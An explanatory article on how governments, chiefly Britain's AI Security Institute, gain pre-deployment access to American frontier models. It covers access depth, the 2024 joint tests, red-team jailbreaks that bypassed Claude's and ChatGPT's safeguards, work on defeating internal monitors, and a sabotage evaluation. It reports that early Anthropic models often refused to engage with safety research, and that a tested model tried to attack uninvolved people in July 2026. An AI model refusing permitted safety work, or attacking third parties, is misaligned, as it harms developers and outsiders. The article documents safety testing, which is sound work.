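# Pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for foreign government evaluators

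## What pre-deployment testing is and who does it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to most customers. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but since 2023 a handful of governments have also done some through technical bodies that study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The best known of these bodies is the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute). Most of the models it wants to test come from American companies, which makes it a foreign evaluator, meaning a government tester from a country other than the developer's own. A foreign evaluator needs someone else's permission before it can start testing.

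### What the testers look for

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under the institute's earlier name, lists the areas it tests. These include misuse, chiefly help with chemical or biological weapons and cyber attacks, and autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long chains of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. The institute also tests how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, and how a model might affect society, for instance by manipulating what people believe.

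The methods vary with the risk. For biology and chemistry, testers give the model sets of questions and longer tasks to see whether it can instruct, troubleshoot and coach, and a second model grades the answers against criteria written by experts. For cyber attacks, they give the model software tools and ask it to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Specialists also probe the model by hand. The most expensive method is the uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. A quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the deepest work takes several weeks.

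Evaluators who wait until release get only the commercial product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result. If testers find a problem before release, the developer can also still strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. The case for early testing is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

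A separate argument for government testing appears in the UK institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which reasons that only governments can test for dangers to national security because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A tester needs to know how a real attack would go to judge whether a model is helping with one. The same argument implies that a government evaluator is never quite a neutral auditor. In mid-2026, for example, the UK institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

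A government that loses pre-deployment access loses mostly early warning, because the tests do not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an outside test to establish that, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that pre-release results are a limited guide to how a model will perform in a real operation.

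### How deep the access goes

Testers and developers negotiate how much access to a model the tester gets. More access generally allows better measurements, but it also exposes more information that the developer or its government would rather keep secret.

Black-box access, the shallowest form, lets testers send inputs and read outputs but see nothing of what happens in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Testers can find many dangerous abilities this way, but finding none gives little assurance, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and a model that fails a task may have had the wrong prompt. The developer reveals fairly little, mainly what an unreleased product can do. But a developer that records the tester's queries can learn the tests, so the AI Security Institute wants protections such as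 a guarantee that companies will not log queries.

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters may screen its inputs and outputs. With safeguards-off access, the developer can give testers a version with the refusals or filters removed or reduced. Companies call a model without the refusal training "helpful-only". Testers learn something about the safeguard from a refusal but almost nothing about the model's underlying ability, which is what matters if someone later breaks the safeguard. The AI Security Institute lists this access first among the things a good evaluation needs.

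A tester given a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards, could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to mount a cyber attack. They treat this as an extreme case, and for a research charity it surely is. A home government (the government of the country where the developer is based) might take the risk more seriously when the evaluator belongs to another state with its own cyber forces.

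A developer may also give testers the model's raw reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary or nothing at all. The raw text helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming, and it can reveal dangerous reasoning that never reaches the final answer. A competitor could also use it to train another model. Charnock and colleagues classify access to both raw reasoning and helpful-only models as black-box access, because the tester does not see the model's internal computations in either case. But the differences between these forms of access matter a good deal to a government deciding what a foreign evaluator may see.

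The next level, partial access, might include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. Both help the tester estimate more accurately what the model can do. But a skilled analyst can also use the probabilities to infer details of the model's size and architecture, which developers guard closely.

The deepest level of access is to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers who can examine and alter a model's internal workings can find abilities and hidden behaviours that questioning misses. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues for deeper access, accepts that companies have good reason to fear an outsider stealing, misusing or publishing the weights.

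Developers can let testers examine a model's internals without giving them a copy of it. They can keep the weights on their own servers and let testers run analyses through a controlled interface, or invite testers to work on site. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes specialised hardware that would pass measurements to the tester but never the weights, on the premise that providers will not otherwise grant such access for fear of exposing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful, and think companies can probably manage the risks with tools from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts and vetted staff.

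That hope seems more justified for private evaluators than for foreign states. A company can sue a contractor that breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it has much less recourse against a government. Nobody can make a tester forget what they learned, and the tester's country may want to build models too. In June 2026, RUSI noted that a group of British firms had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. As precautions, the UK institute divides its staff into groups that see only what they need and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release exercise.

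The length of access matters about as much as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. To save time, the UK institute writes its tests, and even draft reports, before the model arrives. Because testing periods can be this short, a government can use up the whole period by delaying access, without ever refusing it.

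### The British and American institutes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, it was the first government-backed organisation of its kind and a model for later ones in the United States, Japan, France and elsewhere. By mid-2026 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In July 2026 a reorganisation set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved it from the science and technology ministry to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet.

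The UK government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties with defence and the security services, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was largely fair, since weapons and cyber attacks were already its top priorities. Kyle's speech introducing the new name matters more for foreign testing. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute was to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

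The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, tested two American models jointly with its British counterpart in 2024, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. RUSI describes the British and US renamings as a drift from safety to security.

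There is some truth in both readings, but another line of CAISI's mandate affects foreign evaluators more directly. CAISI is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The British institute's closest partner in Washington therefore also has the job of resisting foreign rules. That job could well conflict with a British legal demand to test a model, though not necessarily with a request.

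Britain's institute currently has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The journalist Paul Sandle reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others gave it early access under voluntary agreements. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten critical gaps in British AI safety policy. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain, acting alone, could lose access to technology from abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In October 2026, the government nevertheless tabled an amendment to a cyber security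 bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere.

### Who can say yes or no

A foreign test needs the consent, or at least the silence, of three parties.

Pre-deployment testing depends first on the developer, because it has the model. The developer may agree to testing because an outside test can find weaknesses its own staff missed, or because customers and regulators trust an independent result more. It may refuse, or offer only shallow access for a few days, to protect its secrets and its release date.

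For most of the institute's history, the US government usually said nothing about this testing, and developers could go ahead without its explicit approval. In 2026 it intervened twice. In June an export order barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, which delayed access by 17 days.

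The evaluator's own government also has a choice. It funds the testing body, sets its remit and decides who sees the results. It can turn down a test if it dislikes the conditions, and it can keep asking for access, as Reynolds did, rather than try to compel it. All three parties appear in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), which describes the institute testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

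### From private firm to nationalized developer

How separate the first two parties are depends on how much the state controls the developer. At one end of the range, a private firm decides who may test its models, within ordinary law. The American companies were in this position when their arrangements with the UK institute began.

Under greater state control, a firm remains privately owned but takes direction from the government. According to RUSI, Washington had put pressure on Anthropic in several ways by June 2026, including by issuing the export order and officially designating the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump and other officials had also spoken in favour of taking equity stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. American developers formally give their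 own government early access voluntarily, but RUSI notes that the government can also order them to provide it.

A nationalized developer, at the other end, is one that the state owns or controls closely enough to decide who may use its models. The state can gain that control through shares or by other means. A 10% stake would not normally be enough, but a company with no state shareholder would come close to being nationalized if it needed a government licence for every foreign user. In June 2026 the American government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, but it did so through a single order, and Anthropic otherwise ran its own affairs.

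Nationalizing a developer would leave the firm and its home government making a single decision about foreign access. This could make access harder, because the evaluator would lose a counterpart with commercial reasons to cooperate, and the theft of model weights, which would take away a private firm's competitive advantage, would become a breach of national security. It could also make access easier by removing a private developer's power to turn away a foreign tester whom its government would be happy to admit. States also want things from each other that companies do not, such as intelligence, reassurance about a rival's programme, or the right to inspect in return.

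The US government has not yet had to decide whether to let foreign evaluators test the models of a nationalized developer, or how much to let them see, because it owns none of the leading American developers. Evidence of how a government would decide has to come from the access that governments have had to AI models so far, and from older programmes that states owned or kept secret but that foreigners still got to see: the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet and American nuclear test sites, and China's state-owned aircraft and vaccine makers.

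## The joint US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1 in 2024

In the autumn of 2024, the US and UK institutes both tested two American models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They published a joint report on each. These tests are a useful baseline for the later disputes because the US government was testing the models alongside the UK and was not yet controlling foreign evaluators' access to them.

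The models and their cyber results are now outdated. Epoch AI's *o1*, an entry in the research group's database of models, ranks o1 first of 86 at its release and 124th of 248 by mid-2026. In 2024 the British testers were measuring how often a model could do the work of a cybersecurity apprentice. By 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, they were warning that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. This section reports the 2024 scores mainly to show how the two governments divided the work and how far such results can be relied on.

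### The agreements behind the tests

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on research, explore exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model". They would also share information, in accordance with national laws and contracts. An institute usually learns about an unreleased model on terms agreed with the developer, so those terms could limit what one government passes to the other.

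The summary lists intentions and gives neither institute a right to see anything. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the institutes would work "seamlessly" together. In a joint interview with Raimondo, carried in Insurance Journal's *US, Britain Announce Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety, Testing* (2024), Donelan spoke more modestly and, as it turned out, more accurately of "dividing and conquering and really specializing".

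Only the companies could give access to unreleased models. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined the terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to collaborate closely with the UK institute in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. NIST's outline did not allow the institute to delay or block a release.

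The UK had its own arrangements with developers and had started earlier than the US. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that the UK institute had tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute. The US institute did not yet have an agreement with Anthropic.

The British access in June may have been shallow. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the launch, argues that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. The post contrasts Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have given deeper access without mentioning it.

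### How the institutes ran the tests

US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They tested o1 in only the first three (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The testers ran older models through the same tasks, because a score alone is a poor guide to risk if people can already buy a model that does as well. They compared the upgraded Claude with the June version and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and with the upgraded Claude, which was on sale by then.

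Many of the tasks required the model to work as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with a proposed action, which the software turned into a command and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The software then added the result to the record and sent the next prompt. This loop continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For cyber tasks, the testers added Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency for reverse-engineering compiled software.

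Before the main run, staff tried the agents on practice tasks and fixed problems that were limiting the models' performance. They then gave each model several attempts at most tasks, since an attacker who can see that a hack has failed can try again. The main cyber measure, Pass@10, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. In the US cyber test, an attempt failed if the model did not find the answer within 100 messages.

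The US institute relied on public benchmarks: 40 challenges from hacking competitions, five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical biology, and nine exercises in which the model had to make a machine-learning system better or faster. The institute allowed Claude five attempts at each exercise and o1 ten.

The UK institute used more of its own material. Of its 47 cyber challenges, 32 were private and written by experts in offensive security. Private tasks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, and their writers can design them around a particular kind of misuse. British reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it demanded, on a scale from a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer, through an apprentice with one to three years in security, up to a well-resourced state. No challenge was at either of the two state levels, so a government could have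 learned little, even from a perfect score, about the attacks it probably fears most.

### The scores and how far to trust them

The table gives the main results as percentages, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: competition hacking challenges, ten attempts | 32.5 (35) | 45 (35) |
| UK: cyber tasks at non-expert level, ten attempts | 90 (82) | 79 (90) |
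| UK: cyber tasks at apprentice level, ten attempts | 36 (29) | 36 (46) |
| US: improving machine-learning systems, where 100 is the best human result | 57 (48) | 48 (49) |
| UK: software engineering | 66 (64) | 50 (67) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 (35) | 57 (58) |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as capable as the models already on sale, or slightly more so. On the American hacking challenges, any difference between it and the best older model was within the measurement error. Every model failed three of the British tasks at practitioner level or above.

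In biology, the US institute found that Claude performed well below human experts on laboratory protocols, gene cloning and reading figures, but matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run analysis software.

OpenAI's o1 solved every hacking challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Its biology results were similar to Claude's, although it matched human experts on cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. The US institute also rewrote some of the sequence questions without the multiple-choice options, and scores generally fell, which suggests the models had been getting some of the original questions right by elimination.

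The o1 scores may have been too low because OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults but acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. In one British exercise, models had to complete jobs with tools that might be broken. The older o1-preview succeeded in 73% of attempts and o1 in only 24%. The early version's faults could easily explain such a wide gap between closely related models, though the institutes do not offer that explanation.

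The apprentice-level cyber scores are even less reliable. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in the November report and 46% in the December one. The testers counted 14 tasks the first time and 13 the second, so the difference amounts to about one extra success. The score for o1 is 46% in the technical report's summary, the same as Claude's, but 36% in the report's results section and in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

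The institutes disclosed most of these weaknesses. They called the findings preliminary and partial, and wrote that nobody should read them as a verdict on whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They expected ordinary users, who have more time, to find techniques that the testers had not. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the results may understate what the models could do with a bigger budget. A government worried about the most a model could do would want to know the upper limit of its cyber abilities, but the UK institute wrote that it had lacked the time to assess this for o1.

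### The safeguards on Claude

Both institutes easily got past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. They did not tune any of the attacks to the new version.

The UK institute mainly used an attack it had built months earlier against the June version of Claude. When the institute ran it on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the upgraded model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt, and with 97.8% of requests at least once in five attempts. The institute also tested a private set of requests for help with crimes, which it had prepared in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The model complied with those 71.8% of the time on one attempt and 85.3% over five.

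Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which limits the harm they can do, but with this one Claude still answered 60.1% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 60.6% without it. A second, very simple attack raised Claude's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. However, the new version resisted one publicly known attack better than the old version did. Given 20 attempts at each request, that attack worked on 19% of requests, down from 53%.

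The US institute rated Claude's answers to harmful requests for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

These figures show that the model's built-in defences would not have stopped a determined person, but they do not measure how much damage that person could have done, because the British question-and-answer tests checked only whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate. The institutes also did not assess protections outside the model. They noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems.

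The institutes gave no reason for leaving safeguards out of the o1 report. Perhaps the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, which would have made the results hard to interpret.

### How joint the work was

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* supports that description, referring to "separate but complementary tests". Each institute ran its own tasks with its own staff, and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

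The institutes did share some tools. The US institute used the UK institute's private jailbreak in its own safeguard tests, along with a public attack that the UK institute had modified. It also adapted its hacking and machine-learning tests to Inspect, a software platform that the UK institute had built and made freely available. Their tests with the private jailbreak were the nearest thing in either report to one institute checking the other. Both ran it on requests from the same three HarmBench categories and found that it worked, although they scored the answers differently.

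The UK institute published no biological findings for either model, so the only public results on biology are from the US institute. In November 2024, the UK institute's heads, Ilott and Leung, gave a general reason in *Our First Year*, writing that they could not release all their results because these often contained sensitive material. A foreign government therefore held unpublished findings about two American models in one of the most dangerous domains. It is unclear from the joint reports whether the US institute saw them.

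It is less clear what the US institute gave in return. It had a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Claude, with refusals removed, and used it to grade answers because an ordinary model might have refused to read the worst of them. This was access without safeguards for a narrow purpose, and neither report presents it as a measurement of what Claude could do without refusals. The UK institute may have had the same version, but the reports do not mention it.

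The US institute could also get help from other federal agencies. For o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. According to the o1 report, this help was for the American half of the work. Readers could infer only a little of what the specialists thought from the published scores.

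The visible sharing ran mostly from Britain to the United States, which probably helps explain why the arrangement suited Washington. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the UK institute's funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart. The UK institute had more tests to offer, and American officials got to use some of them. But this advantage was temporary, since a better-equipped American institute would have less need of a British one. TIME also judged that the US institute might be better placed to secure access to the leading models alone if necessary.

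### What reached the developers, and whether it changed anything

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before each model came out, and published them afterwards. The Claude report appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after the model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the launch, states that both institutes had tested a version of the model but does not include their findings.

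Neither report gives the number of days the testing lasted. Both call the testing period "limited", and NIST's summaries say that more time and money could have broadened the findings. According to TIME, the companies had agreed not to keep logs of the British tests that ran on their servers, which would have limited what they could learn about the testing.

There is no public evidence that the findings changed either release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude after hearing from both institutes, and neither institute reported whether the company had strengthened the safeguards in response. TIME found that the UK institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The companies may therefore have made changes privately.

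The tests also found nothing that would stop a launch. Both models were roughly as capable as products already on sale, and Claude's safeguards had a weakness common to the industry. Nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarming result, or whether a foreign government should be among the first to hear of it. The fact that the governments cooperated easily in 2024 is therefore limited evidence about how either would behave with a more dangerous model.

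### Testing an open model with Singapore

In October and November 2024, the two institutes also worked with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to test Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already released for anyone to download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise as a pilot that the three institutes ran before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The exercise was much closer to the joint test in the April memorandum than the work on Claude and o1 was.

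The three teams chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover anything about Llama. They met every week and wrote down each choice, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be.

On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, the American, British and Singaporean evaluators first got results that differed by more than five percentage points, even though they had used nearly the same method. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

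Scores varied more on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The US institute scored Llama at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK institute at 73.3. This time the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The US institute alone ran a third test, in 14 languages, and found that Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The network concluded that native speakers from member countries could help make such tests fairer.

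The teams collaborated more fully on the Llama tests than on those of Claude and o1. They could compare everything because they had no unreleased model to protect, and a third country could take part on equal terms. They could also publish their disagreements. Two competent government teams tested the same Llama model on the same benchmark, and their scores differed by more than nine points because they wrote their prompts differently. That difference is larger than five of the six gaps between Claude and its best competitor in the table above.

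## British testing of American models without legal power, 2023 to mid-2026

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and Britain had no law to compel them if they refused. It has still kept getting early access to American models, including one in 2026 that Anthropic withheld from the public because of what hackers might do with it.

### The Bletchley pledge

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met representatives of ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind are counted separately). China was not among the countries. In the short chair's statement that resulted, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test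 the next generation of models before and after release.

The statement gave foreign evaluators very little assurance of access. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed "within their countries", under their own laws, and in working with other governments "as appropriate". Read literally, that put the United States in charge of testing American models. Other countries where a model would be sold could hope to receive the results if the testing government could share them safely. Under the statement, those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, which gave Britain a reason to ask for access. But no company promised to give a particular model to a particular government, and the participants set no deadline, minimum depth of access or penalty for refusing.

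In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) called this a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". British ministers and American executives may well have left with different ideas of what the companies had promised.

Britain moved quickly to use the pledge. Its new institute's first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

### Doubts about the pledge in 2024

The first complaints came from people close to the developers. In February 2024 China Daily, relaying a Financial Times story, reported that they wanted the institute to work faster and had pointed out that no law obliged a company to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice".

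Members of Parliament soon began to suspect that some companies were not honouring the agreement. In April Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had seen developers' upcoming models before release and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, but would not give details. In May, as Computer Weekly reported, Clark's committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to access unreleased models. It asked the government to name the models tested before release, summarise the findings and say whether developers had made any changes.

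UK AISI's own account that month was inconclusive. The institute wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies but mentioned only one frontier model it had tested before deployment. That is a low number for ten companies in half a year, even though some of them had no new frontier model to offer.

Access then improved. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all come forward, which officials attributed to the institute being "world leading". In October 2025 a minister said that more than 30 models had been tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That figure covers testing both before and after deployment, so it does not show how many models the companies submitted early.

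Outsiders still cannot easily tell which companies have kept the promise. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The government replied that it does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This discretion probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also protects any that have stopped.

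### Testing safeguards and conduct

The most direct benefit to developers comes from the institute's red team, the staff who attack models to find their weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four testers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, so the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice.

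The team then sends its results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Xander Davies, the American computer scientist who leads the team. Security researchers have long worked with software companies in a similar way, privately disclosing flaws so that the companies can fix them. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of UK AISI's posts, the institute published a piece in early September 2025 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, on how far that practice would apply to AI. Eleven days later, the institute described its "ongoing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI" on making their models more secure.

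The institute's work has since become more ambitious. In February 2026 it published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on many different requests. In July the institute reported on attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies run internally. Testers can hardly make such attempts without seeing defences that ordinary customers never encounter.

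Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. The number of vulnerabilities fixed would be a better measure of its influence. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) presents the findings as a way to strengthen developers' safeguards but does not give that number.

Anthropic has also let the institute study how unreleased models behave when they have an opportunity to do something wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test of whether four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would try to sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but found that the early Opus 4.5 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, often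 refused to engage with the safety research. In April 2026 UK AISI ran an improved version of the test on early copies of two more Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and added an exercise that places the model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues.

Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, expanding an existing collaboration. It is owned by an American company but has its headquarters in London, which makes it the least foreign of the institute's main partners. Microsoft reached an agreement with the institute in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

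By 2026 companies were giving the institute much more access than commercial customers got. In cyber tests, its staff could switch off the filters that block dangerous use, and in research published that October they could read the full, unsummarised reasoning of every model they analysed, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They still had no information about how developers had trained those models. The companies provided all of this access under agreements they could decline to renew.

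### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

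The institute tested Mythos Preview on individual hacking challenges and on a simulated attack on a company's network. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", is harder. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary of the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

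These results gave British officials information that a score on separate challenges would not have, because an attacker has to carry the result of each step into the next. Someone using a model that can do this unaided needs much less skill.

The tests do not appear to have led Anthropic to restrict the model, since it announced the restriction before the institute published anything. Anthropic may have had the institute's early results by then, but the reason it gave was its own fear of misuse. The British findings gave outside support to an alarming claim Anthropic had made about its own product, and security experts cited them widely.

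Britain's head start was short. Within a month the institute reported that a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed one of its attack simulations from start to finish. A government that learned about such abilities only when the models became generally available would have had a few weeks less to prepare, and a few weeks is not much time to secure a hospital or a power company.

### What each side gets from the arrangement

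Developers get expert testing without paying for it. The British government has put £360 million into the institute, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies for salaries that mostly go no higher than £145,000. The American institute, CAISI, was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Some British staff come from the intelligence agencies and know about real attacks, and a company would struggle to hire people with that knowledge.

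Developers gain the credibility of an independent result and a record of voluntary cooperation. That record makes it harder to argue for compulsory testing, which most developers presumably want to avoid.

Britain mainly gets early warning from the testing. The findings go to the NCSC and other security bodies, which can advise companies and public services on what to prepare for. British officials can also use the findings in discussions with other governments. By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach in some ways.

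The institute depends on developers more than they depend on it. A developer that turned the institute away would lose a capable tester, but could still test the model itself or hire a private firm. The institute has no substitute for an unreleased model. Its best protection against losing access has been to do work that nobody else does as well.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, an American model that UK AISI was testing tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find a protected piece of data. They ran seven models through the exercise 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and access to the open internet, to give the models what a real attacker has.

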